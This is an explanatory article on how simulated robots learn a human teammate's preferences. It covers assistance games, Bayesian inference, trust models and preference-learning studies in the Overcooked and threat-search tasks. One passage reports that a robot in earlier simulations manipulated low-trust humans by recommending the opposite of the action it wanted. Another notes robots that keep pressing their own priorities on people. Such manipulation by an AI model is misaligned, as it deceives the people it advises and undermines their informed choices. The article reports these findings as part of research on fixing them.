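# How robots learn and adapt to a human teammate's preferences in simulation

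## The task, the hidden preference and the simulated teammate

Human–robot teaming, a branch of robotics, studies how people and machines work on a task together. A standing problem is that a robot can have a good model of the task but no information about how its human teammate wants it done. The robot usually estimates the teammate's preference from their behaviour, then picks actions that suit the estimate. Much of this research is done in simulation, where the "robot" may be a video game character, a simulated machine with joints, or only a program that gives recommendations. The teammate may be a person at a keyboard or another program.

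Overcooked is a two-player cooking game that researchers use as a testbed for cooperation. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a layout in which the players can fill orders for soup made with either three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns points faster. Suppose the teammate dislikes onions and fetches tomatoes every time. A robot that has only practised with teammates who make onion soup keeps fetching onions, and adding an onion to a pot of tomatoes makes a soup that fills neither order.

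The wish for tomato soup is a preference rather than a goal, because either soup completes the task. This distinction depends on how the task is described. If the task were "cook what the teammate has in mind", the dish would be the goal, and some of the literature treats it that way. Preferences also differ from skill. A teammate who fumbles at the pot is slow whichever soup they like, and the useful response is to take over some of the work, not to change the recipe. Habits are harder to tell apart from preferences. Someone who always walks clockwise round the counter, when both ways are equally long, is predictable, but that doesn't suggest they would mind going the other way. The tomato cook takes extra steps to use tomatoes, which is better evidence of a preference but not proof, because they may not have noticed that onions are quicker.

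Preferences also differ in whether they concern the teammate's own actions, the robot's actions or the joint plan. The teammate may want to handle tomatoes personally and not care what the robot carries. They may object to the robot putting onions in the pot. Or they may want the two of them to make tomato soup, whoever carries the ingredients. A robot that mistakes a preference about the teammate's own actions for one about the joint plan will start fetching tomatoes when the teammate would rather it fetched the dishes.

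### The assistance game

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the two players stand, what they hold and what is in the pot. An *action* is one move, such as a step to the left or picking up an onion. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, from what the agent has observed. A *reward function* scores states and actions, and researchers use it to represent an agent's preferences. It is very often a weighted sum. Yu and colleagues count game events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and multiply each count by a number called a *reward weight*. A large weight on tomato events represents a strong liking for tomatoes.

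The assistance game puts a hidden preference into this machinery. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, introduced it under the name "hidden-goal Markov decision process", and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the more general form. Their game consists of

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

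with these parts:

- $S$, the set of states;
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after both have acted;
- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters, of which one, $\theta$, is the human's actual preference;
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward function, which both players share;
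- $P_0$, the probabilities of the starting state and of $\theta$;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$ but the robot does not, though both know how likely each value was before the draw. At every step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward $R$ and see what the other did. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of $R$.

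A robot can share a human's reward without acquiring the human's appetites. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that this person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. The shared reward $R$ scores the human having the coffee.

The two founding works treat the human's policy differently. Fern and colleagues take it as a given part of the problem, like the transition rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human choose a policy, as the robot does, which gives the human a reason to teach. In their office example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let $\theta$ be the value of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ that of a staple, with every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. A human with $\theta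 = 0.52$ who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes only that $\theta$ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead made one of each, and the robot took this to mean "nearly indifferent", the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human would give up 0.04 in the demonstration and gain 3.2 afterwards, so acting as if the robot were absent is not always the best way to show it what one wants.

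### Why a fixed human policy helps

Most of the methods in this field nevertheless fix the human policy, because it turns a problem with two decision-makers into a problem with one. Suppose the designer writes down $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, the probability of each human action in each state under each preference. From the robot's side the teammate is now part of the environment, and the chance of the next state depends only on the current state, the robot's own action and the hidden $\theta$:

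$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a sequential decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state. Here the unseen part is $\theta$, and the teammate's actions are the observations that give evidence about it. Fern and colleagues describe the same problem as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal, where the robot doesn't know which one it is in. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), who built an assistant for construction tasks in a Minecraft-like world, call it an "assistance POMDP" in *AssistanceZero*. A robot policy that solves it is a *best response* to the given human policy.

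Fern and colleagues proved that solving the reduced problem is still PSPACE-complete, even when every action has only one possible outcome, and no one knows a fast general algorithm for problems of this kind. Their proof relies on a teammate whose actions reveal nothing about the goal until the episode ends, whereas real teammates usually reveal something sooner.

The problem takes more computation when the human is free to choose how to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the full game also reduces to a POMDP, but its single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who must prescribe a human action for every possible $\theta$ at each step. With five human actions and ten possible preferences, there are $5^{10}$ prescriptions, or nearly ten million, not counting the robot's own actions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For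 Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. In their solutions to larger problems, the simulated human teaches, and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the preference may change from round to round, but not in response to how the pair plays. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Over many rounds, the paper's algorithms bring the pair's average reward to at least about 63 per cent ($1 - 1/e$) of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two complexity classes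 that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

A fixed policy is a simplification, because people learn and change what they do when the robot does something odd. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) paired a robot assistant with a simulated human who was still learning which options gave the best rewards. The robot usually helped if it had the right model of how the human learned, but if it assumed the human was an expert who made occasional mistakes, it could leave the human worse off than with no robot.

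### From actions to a belief

With a human policy in hand, the robot can keep a *belief*, a probability $b(\theta)$ for every preference the teammate might have. When it sees the teammate take action $a^H$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{b_t(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b_t(\theta')\,\pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta')}$$

After each observed action, the robot raises the probability of the preferences under which that action was likely and lowers the probability of the others. These probabilities make up the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal pair of policies exists that depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot doesn't need to remember the rest of the history. Estimating a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement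 Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the Bayesian version, which combines prior knowledge with an expert's observed actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

Everything now hangs on $\pi_H$. If the designer assumes a teammate who never errs, one stray onion rules out the tomato lover for good. The standard remedy is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but any action can occur:

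$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta)\right)}$$

$Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward the teammate can expect from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Fern and colleagues compute it without the assistant in the environment, so the person they model acts as though working alone. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the teammate picks the better action. The choice is random when $\beta$ is zero, and the probability of picking the best action approaches one as $\beta$ grows towards infinity. The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

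Suppose the robot in the kitchen considers only two possible teammates, one who loves tomato and one who only wants points, and each values their favoured ingredient one unit of $Q$ above the other. With $\beta = 1$, the tomato lover reaches for a tomato 73 per cent of the time and the points player 27 per cent. If the robot starts from even odds, its belief that it is working with the tomato lover rises to 73 per cent after the teammate takes one tomato, 88 per cent after two and 95 per cent after three. With $\beta = 3$, it reaches 95 per cent after the first tomato, so a single slip could mislead the robot unless the teammate really is that precise.

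Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulation that overestimating a person's rationality level, $\beta$, does much more harm than underestimating it. They generated feedback from simulated humans with a known reward function and a known $\beta$, and compared robots that assumed $\beta = 1$, robots that estimated $\beta$ from a short calibration phase, and robots that had the true value. Robots that assumed too high a value became overconfident because they learned from the human's mistakes as if they were good choices. The researchers therefore recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available.

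Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula by assuming only that a person's choices are, on average, close to the best option. They also show that it covers much more than single actions. Giving a full demonstration, comparing two robot motions and switching the robot off can all count as choices from a set of options, even when nobody laid the options out. The rule remains the standard model of human choice, surely in part because it is convenient. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns reward functions learned from people's judgements of AI outputs, still starts from it. It lets $\beta$ vary with the expected reliability of each judgement instead of using the usual single fixed value. The rule's obvious weakness is that it treats errors as random, while people also err in consistent directions.

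### The loop

In most methods, the robot repeatedly observes what the teammate does, revises its estimate of the preference, and acts. The estimate can be implicit. In the approach of Yu and colleagues, the robot's policy takes the history of the game as input and learns to encode whatever about the partner is useful for choosing the next move, without producing an explicit probability that, for example, the partner likes tomatoes.

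Fern and colleagues average each robot action's value over the possible goals, weighted by the robot's belief in each goal, and choose the action with the highest average. Suppose that fetching the right ingredient is worth 1, fetching the wrong one is worth −1, and fetching a dish, which either soup needs, is worth 0.5. After the teammate fetches one tomato, the robot's belief in tomato soup is 73 per cent. Fetching a tomato then has an expected value of 0.46, so the robot fetches a dish instead. After the second tomato the value rises to 0.76, and the robot starts fetching tomatoes too. The formula has a known limitation. It assumes that all doubt will vanish after the next step, so actions that only gather information, such as asking a question, have no value under it. The robot has to look further ahead to see the value of such actions.

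### Whose reward the robot pursues

A robot can infer a teammate's preference without serving it. In an assistance game it does serve the preference, because the robot and the human share one reward function. In Yu and colleagues' game, the partner maximises a hidden reward of its own while the robot maximises the ordinary score. Their robot helps make tomato soup because that is how it scores points with this partner. In the kitchen, serving the preference and maximising the score lead to much the same behaviour. The behaviour differs when the preference lowers the score and the robot could earn more points by working around the teammate.

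Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, separated the two inside one task. A human and a recommender robot search a town for threats. At each site the robot advises whether to send in an armoured robot first, which protects the human but takes time. Both have a reward function of the form

$$R = -w_h \cdot (\text{health lost}) - w_c \cdot (\text{time lost})$$

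with weights that may differ between them. One version of the robot assumes that the human's weights equal its own. Another learns the human's weights and uses them to predict the human's choices and trust, but goes on advising by its own. The third learns them and adopts them. Only the third adapts to the preference in the full sense, and the second shows that a robot can have an accurate model of a person and still press its own priorities on them.

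Following the teammate's preference is not always the right design. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) contrasts a leader-assistant team, in which the robot adopts the human's reward function, with a team of equal partners, in which the robot keeps its own because it may know something the human does not. In one task, a user steers a robot arm towards the left of two bottles, but the robot rates the one on the right higher. The arm starts by moving straight ahead while the robot monitors the user's joystick input. If the user goes along with this, the robot leads them to the right-hand bottle, but if they keep pushing left, it gives way to keep their trust.

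### Simulated teammates, simulated worlds

The main reason to test all this in simulation is that the experimenter sets the simulated teammate's true reward weights and can check the robot's estimate against them. A real person's weights can't be measured directly. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses a version of the threat-search task and, as a first step, varies the gap between the simulated human's weights and the robot's to see how it affects the human's trust. With real participants, the nearest equivalent is to ask them about their preferences. Before each mission, Bhat and colleagues had people set a slider between saving the soldier's health and saving time.

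Simulation is also cheap to repeat. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* averages its comparison over 100,000 simulated runs, where Bhat and colleagues had 12 participants.

The simulated teammates in these studies vary in realism. A *scripted* partner follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as "keep putting tomatoes in the pot". Another kind computes its actions from a chosen reward function, often by the Boltzmann rule. Both allow a clean test of a single preference, but the test is circular if the robot assumes Boltzmann choices and the teammate is built to make them. Such a test can hardly expose the robot's most likely problem with real people, which is that they don't choose that way. Ghosal and colleagues partly address this by also testing on simulated humans with systematic biases, and a fitted $\beta$ still improved the estimates.

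A partner *learned from human data* imitates recorded play, but Yu and colleagues found that the learned models available for Overcooked reproduced only a narrow part of what human players do and supported only kitchens without tomatoes. A crude scripted partner was a better test of the preference in the example above.

The teammate can also be a *real person acting in the simulator*. Yu and colleagues recruited 60 people and let them play freely before asking them to score as high as they could. This order was sensible because someone told to maximise points may drop their preference and adapt to the robot. Real people behave in ways that nobody programmed, but the experimenter doesn't know their preferences in advance.

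The simulated worlds also vary, from simple grids to physics engines. Overcooked is a grid, and so are the 49-square map on which Fern and colleagues' assistant opens doors for a player and the coloured grids of Ghosal and colleagues. The building world of Laidlaw and colleagues is a block grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. It has over 20,000 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment, but does not simulate motors, balance or friction. Bhat and colleagues built their threat-search task in Unreal Engine, a platform for three-dimensional games, but the robot that learns has no body and only two actions, to recommend the armoured robot or not. Simulated bodies appear in locomotion and some household tasks, where a physics engine calculates how joints move and what they touch. Nikolaidis and colleagues trained human and robot together in a virtual environment and also ran other experiments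 on physical robot arms.

A grid removes perception and motor control, so when the robot brings the wrong ingredient, the error is in its estimate of the teammate's preference or in its plan. But a grid can't represent preferences about how a robot with a body moves, such as how fast its arm approaches someone.

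## Inferring preference weights from a teammate's choices

A robot that gives advice can learn something about its teammate each time they accept or reject the advice. But a teammate may accept advice because they agree with it or only because they trust the robot, and in the second case accepting is weak evidence of what they want. The threat-search task of Bhat and colleagues shows how a robot can allow for this. It is a good first example because the robot has only one number to learn and the method fits into a few short formulas.

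At each site, a drone reports the chance that an armed threat is inside. The robot, which also has some prior information that the human lacks, recommends whether to send in the armoured robot first ("protection"), and the human decides.

### One number for health against time

Written out in full, the reward at one site for agent $o$, which is either the human ($h$) or the robot ($r$), is

$$R^o(D,a) = -w_h^o\, h(D,a) - w_c^o\, c(a)$$

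Here $D$ is 1 if a threat is present and 0 if not, and $a$ is 1 if the human uses protection and 0 if not. The function $h$ gives the health cost, which arises only when the human meets a threat unprotected, and $c$ gives the time cost of protection. The weights $w_h^o$ and $w_c^o$ set how much each cost matters to that agent. The rest of this section calls the human's health weight $w$. The robot assumes that the human's two weights add up to 1, so the time weight is $1-w$. A person with $w = 0.8$ minds a unit of health cost four times as much as a unit of time cost.

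How much the robot can learn about a person's health weight $w$ from a choice depends on how dangerous the site looks. In the simulations of *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, an injury and a deployment of the armoured robot each carry a penalty of 10 units. If the chance of a threat is $d$, the expected penalty is $10dw$ for going in unprotected and $10(1-w)$ for using protection, so protection is better when $w$ is above $1/(1+d)$. At a site with a 25 per cent chance of a threat, that threshold is 0.8, so a person who wants protection there probably cares a great deal about health. At 90 per cent the threshold is 0.53, and someone who still goes in unprotected probably has a weight below that. Choices at sites with different levels of danger therefore let the robot narrow the range of likely weights from above and below.

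### Trust as a record of good and bad advice

The robot also needs an estimate of how far the human trusts it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that learns a separate set of trust parameters for each person. It represents trust, a number between 0 and 1, by a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Good advice adds to $\alpha$ and bad advice adds to $\beta$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann rule.) Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, write trust after $i$ sites as

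$$t_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_i, \beta_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} p_j\, v^s, \qquad \beta_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} (1-p_j)\, v^f$$

The starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ represent a person's trust at the start of the task, and the step sizes $v^s$ and $v^f$ set how strongly a success or a failure affects that trust. The term $p_j$ is 1 if following the advice at site $j$ would have given the human at least as much reward as doing the opposite, and 0 otherwise. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* lists the same four personal parameters but omits the step sizes from its printed formula.

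The mean of the distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Suppose a person has $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 4$, which gives a mean trust of 0.6, and that each piece of good advice adds 1 to $\alpha$ while each piece of bad advice adds 2 to $\beta$. One more piece of good advice would raise the mean to 0.64, and one piece of bad advice would lower it to 0.50. Trust also becomes steadier as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow, because each new outcome is a smaller share of their total. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) lists both the stronger effect of failures and this gradual settling among the known properties of human trust that the model reproduces.

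The value of $p_j$ depends on what happened at the site. Advice to use protection counts as a failure if the building turns out to be empty, even if the odds justified it. This fits how people react. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 sites each and report their trust on a slider after every one. Trust usually rose after advice that turned out to be right and fell after advice that turned out to be wrong. The researchers fitted the four personal numbers to each participant's first 20 reports and refitted them after every five sites. The predictions were typically off by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the model did worse with a group whose trust swung rapidly up and down.

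The robot can't work out $p_j$ without knowing something about the human's preference. If there was a threat inside and the two costs are equal, advice to use protection was good for someone with a health weight above 0.5 and bad for someone with a weight below 0.5. A robot with the wrong weight will therefore misjudge how good its past advice was, and so misjudge the human's trust.

### Following advice and choosing alone

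The human model combines trust with the Boltzmann rule. If the robot recommends action $a$, the human follows the advice with probability equal to their trust, $t$. Otherwise they ignore it and choose for themselves, which may still lead them to the recommended action. The probabilities of agreeing and refusing are

$$P(\text{agree}) = t + (1-t)\,q_a, \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = (1-t)(1-q_a)$$

where $q_a$ is the probability that the human would pick $a$ unaided. The Boltzmann rule gives this probability, with the rationality parameter now written $\kappa$. The expected reward at the current site, $\mathbb{E}[R^h(a)]$, takes the place of $Q$, so the modelled human doesn't plan ahead.

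Bhat and colleagues call this the "bounded rationality disuse model". "Disuse" means that a person who distrusts the robot stops using its advice. The 2022 experiment was instead based on the assumption that such a person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Guo and colleagues had already found in simulation that, under this assumption, the robot manipulated the person when trust was low by recommending the opposite of the action it was aiming for. They corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust. Bhat and colleagues report that their disuse model removes the manipulation without that added reward, provided that the robot's reward function matches the human's.

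The older assumption would also have made preferences impossible to learn from choices. Under reverse psychology, a person with trust $t$ refuses with probability $1-t$ whether they care about health or time, so a refusal fits every weight equally well. The disuse model that Guo and colleagues simulated had a similar problem, because a person who ignored the robot put on protective gear with a probability equal to the reported danger, whatever their priorities. Bhat and colleagues replaced that rule with a Boltzmann choice based on the person's own weights. In their model, all the information about the preference comes from the term $q_a$.

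### One update, worked through

The robot updates its belief over possible health weights, $b_i(w)$, by Bayes' rule after the human responds at site $i$:

$$b_{i+1}(w) \propto \begin{cases} \left(t_i + (1-t_i)\,q_a(w)\right) b_i(w) & \text{if the human agrees} \\ (1-t_i)\left(1-q_a(w)\right) b_i(w) & \text{if the human refuses} \end{cases}$$

The robot then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

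As an invented example, suppose the health weight can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the robot initially gives each value equal probability. At the current site, entering without protection has an expected penalty of 3 times the health weight, and using protection has a penalty of 2 times the time weight. Trust is 0.6 and $\kappa$ is 1. The robot advises no protection.

For a person with a health weight of 0.2, unprotected entry costs 0.6 and protection costs 1.6, so they would choose to go in unprotected 73 per cent of the time if left alone. Their probability of agreeing is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.73 = 0.89$. The same steps for the other weights give these figures:

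| Health weight | Would go in unprotected if left alone | Agrees | Refuses | Belief after agreement | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

A refusal raises the mean health weight from 0.50 to about 0.60, while an agreement lowers it only to about 0.47. Even the most health-minded person agrees 65 per cent of the time, with trust alone accounting for 60 of those points. Because agreement is common under every weight, it does little to distinguish between them. If trust stayed at 0.6, three agreements in a row at identical sites would lower the mean to about 0.41, a slightly smaller change than a single refusal causes.

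Trust affects how much the robot learns from agreement but not from refusal. In this model, people refuse only when they are judging for themselves, so the factor $1-t$ is the same for every weight and cancels when the robot rescales. A refusal moves the mean to 0.60 at any level of trust below 1. An agreement lowers it to 0.35 when trust is zero, but only to 0.49 when trust is 0.9. A highly trusted robot therefore learns mostly from refusals, which become rarer as trust grows.

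The robot also has to account for its own advice when it interprets an action. If it had recommended protection at the same site and the human had gone in unprotected, the mean would have dropped to 0.35, compared with 0.47 when the human went in unprotected on the robot's advice. A robot that recorded only the human's actions would miss this difference.

The calculation assumes that trust is known. In the experiments, the robot could fit its trust model to the slider reports, but few people outside a laboratory would rate their trust after every decision. Without those reports, the robot would have to estimate both trust and preference from the same choices, and a teammate who agrees with the robot might trust it or might just have similar priorities.

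### What the robot does with the estimate

The robot uses the mean of its belief as its estimate of the health weight. When the robot compares the two actions at a single site, the mean gives the same result as the full belief, because the expected reward is linear in the weight. When the robot predicts what the human will do, the mean gives only an approximation, because the Boltzmann rule isn't linear.

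To choose its advice, the robot plans through the remaining sites with trust as the state. It works backwards from the last site, a procedure called value iteration, and gives each possible recommendation the value

$$Q_i(s_i, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^r_i(a)\right] + \gamma \sum_{s_{i+1}} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a)\, V_{i+1}(s_{i+1})$$

The first term is the reward the robot expects at this site, and the second is the discounted value of the human's trust in the robot at the next site. Trust is valuable because it makes the human more likely to follow later advice. The state does not include the robot's belief about the weight, so the robot never gives advice just to learn from the human's reaction.

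Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the robot, which differ in where they use this estimate. The *non-learner* makes no estimate and uses its own weights throughout. The *non-adaptive learner* uses the estimate to predict the human's choices and to judge whether its advice was good for the human, but not to plan. The *adaptive learner* uses it for planning too.

Bhat and colleagues expected the non-learner and the non-adaptive learner to give somewhat different advice, even though both pursue the same reward, because a robot that better predicts the human's trust and behaviour may plan differently. Comparing the two shows whether it helps to understand the human without adopting their priorities.

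### The experiment with twelve students

Bhat and colleagues recruited 12 engineering students at the University of Michigan, with a mean age of about 22. Each completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each version of the robot. This "within-subjects" design let the researchers compare each person's trust across the three versions, which is useful because some people are far more trusting than others. They varied the order of the robots between participants so that practice would not favour one version.

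Participants reported their trust on a slider from 0 to 100 after each site and filled in a nine-item trust questionnaire by Muir after each mission. The researchers used a repeated-measures analysis of variance to test whether the three averages differed by more than chance would explain. They then compared the averages in pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons.

The adaptive learner came out ahead on every measure:

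| Measure | Overall test | Adaptive learner vs non-learner | Adaptive vs non-adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire after the mission | F(2,22) = 11.96, p < 0.001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.014 |
| Average slider trust | F(2,22) = 4.97, p = 0.017 | p = 0.044 | not significant |
| Slider trust at the last site | F(2,22) = 7.46, p = 0.003 | p = 0.044 | p = 0.057 |
| Number of times the human chose the recommended action | F(2,22) = 13.73, p < 0.001 | p = 0.003 | p = 0.009 |

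A robot that adopts someone's priorities tends to recommend what they would have done anyway, so the number of agreements can rise without anyone relying on the robot more. The trust ratings are better evidence that participants noticed the difference and liked it.

The 12 students in the study trusted a robot that adopted their weights more than one that kept its own, but the sample is too small to estimate the difference precisely and too uniform to show whether other people would react the same way. The comparison also favoured the adaptive learner. The researchers started its belief from a uniform distribution, in which every weight is equally likely, and used the same distribution to set the fixed weights of the other two robots, so those weights were not based on any data. Bhat and colleagues point this out and suggest repeating the comparison with weights based on earlier participants.

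It is also unclear how well the method would handle more complex preferences. With two objectives whose weights add up to one, the robot only has to estimate one number, and it has 40 yes-or-no choices to learn from. Bhat and colleagues write that the method extends to more objectives but needs more computation. It would also need more evidence, since the same 40 choices would have to determine several weights. Adding more actions would make it harder to judge the robot's advice. With two options, the robot can compare its advice with the only alternative, but the researchers note in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment* that with several options it is less clear what a person would consider good advice.

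### When the robot starts with better weights

The same researchers ran the comparison that the smaller study had suggested and reported it in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment*. Their two experiments had 54 participants in total, all students at the same university. Both experiments used the same three robots and mission length but differed in the robot's starting belief about the health weight.

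In one experiment, with 30 participants, the robot started with an informed belief. The researchers had run the learning algorithm on choices from their earlier data and combined the results into an average distribution, which leaned towards saving health. In the other, with 24 participants, the robot started from the uniform distribution, as in the 12-person study. The averages were as follows:

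| Starting belief | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed | Agreements out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed | Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Informed | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uniform | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
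| Uniform | Agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Uniform | Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Uniform | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform start, adapting still helped. Average trust differed significantly among the three robots (F(2,46) = 14.16, p < 0.001), and participants trusted the adaptive learner more than the non-learner (p < 0.001) and the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.003). They also agreed with it more often and reported less frustration with it. With the informed start, the robots did not differ significantly in average trust (F(2,58) = 0.31, p = 0.74) or number of agreements, and participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner in future than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). The researchers suggest that even small changes in the robot's priorities may have made it harder to predict, but they did not test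 this.

Adapting seems to have helped mainly by correcting a bad starting guess. The adaptive learner got about 36 agreements per mission in both experiments, whereas the non-learner got 36 from a good start and 28 from a poor one. The experiments used different groups of people, so the comparison between them is rough, but a gap of eight sites in 40 is large. The non-adaptive learner did hardly better than the non-learner anywhere, which suggests that a robot gains little trust by estimating someone's priorities if it doesn't change its advice to match.

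The result with the informed start does not show that an average weight is good enough in general. The researchers took the average from people much like their participants, and most people in this task lean towards saving health. In a more varied population, or a task where people disagree more, an average would suit fewer people, so adapting to each person would help more. The study also found no significant difference among 30 people, but it could have missed a small one.

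People trusted the adaptive learner more, but team performance did not differ significantly between the robots in either experiment. The researchers measured performance by combining the health and time left at the end of the mission, weighted by the preference each person had stated on a slider beforehand. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* offers a likely reason. The screen already showed the drone's threat estimate and the search times, so people could decide well without help. They made much the same choices whichever robot advised them, and the adaptive learner's advice matched those choices more often.

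The tests also do not show how accurately the robot learned the weight, because they do not compare its estimate with the preference on the slider. They compare trust, agreement, workload and performance. The high agreement from a uniform start is indirect evidence that the estimate was good enough to choose between two actions, but it does not show that the estimate was correct.

The samples may overlap, so they should not be added together. Bhat and colleagues describe the 12-person results as initial results from a project whose full results appeared in the larger paper, so some or all of the 12 may be among the 24. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* also reports a user study with 24 participants and the same averages as the uniform-start experiment. The evidence that adapting increases trust may therefore come from only 24 people.

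### Why equal weights are not neutral

The simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* help explain why the uniform start did so badly. The researchers varied the health weights of the human and the robot and recorded trust at the end of the mission, with threats at either 30 or 70 per cent of sites. Trust was lower when a cautious human worked with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse, and it fell further when threats were common. At low threat levels, even a badly matched robot could keep the human's trust.

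They then compared an adaptive robot with one whose health weight stayed at 0.5. The fixed robot did as well as the adaptive one with simulated humans who cared more about time, and lost trust only with those who cared more about health. With both costs set to 10, the fixed robot counts protection as a certain loss of 5 and unprotected entry as a loss of 5 times the chance of a threat, so it recommends going in unprotected unless a threat is certain. Its advice therefore suits people who care mainly about time, while the adaptive robot learns to recommend protection to those who want it. If real participants lean towards health, as the researchers' earlier data suggest, a robot with equal weights is a poor match for most of them.

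In the simulations, trust is generally low when human and robot are both extremely risk-averse, even though their preferences match perfectly, and especially when there are few threats. The robot keeps recommending protection because both give heavy weight to avoiding injury. But if only 30 per cent of sites have threats, the armoured robot is unnecessary at the other 70 per cent, and the simulated human, who judges advice by its outcome, rates it poorly each time. The chapter concludes that a robot might do better to adopt an extreme preference only in part, but leaves that idea for future research. The simulated humans' trust parameters come from participants in the 2022 experiment, but the simulated humans follow the same rules for trust and choice that the robot assumes, so the test is partly circular.

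All these studies treat a person's preference weights as constant throughout a mission. That may be wrong, since someone who has lost most of their health might reasonably start to value the rest more. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) uses choices from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to learn a reward function whose weights change with the state. The researchers compared these weights with constant ones in simulation, at risk levels chosen to bring out a difference. The changing weights led to better trust and team performance, particularly when the mission passed through a wider range of states. The researchers have not yet shown that people notice the difference, and they present the work as preparation for an experiment with human participants.

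## Grouping teammates into types and learning over repeated rounds

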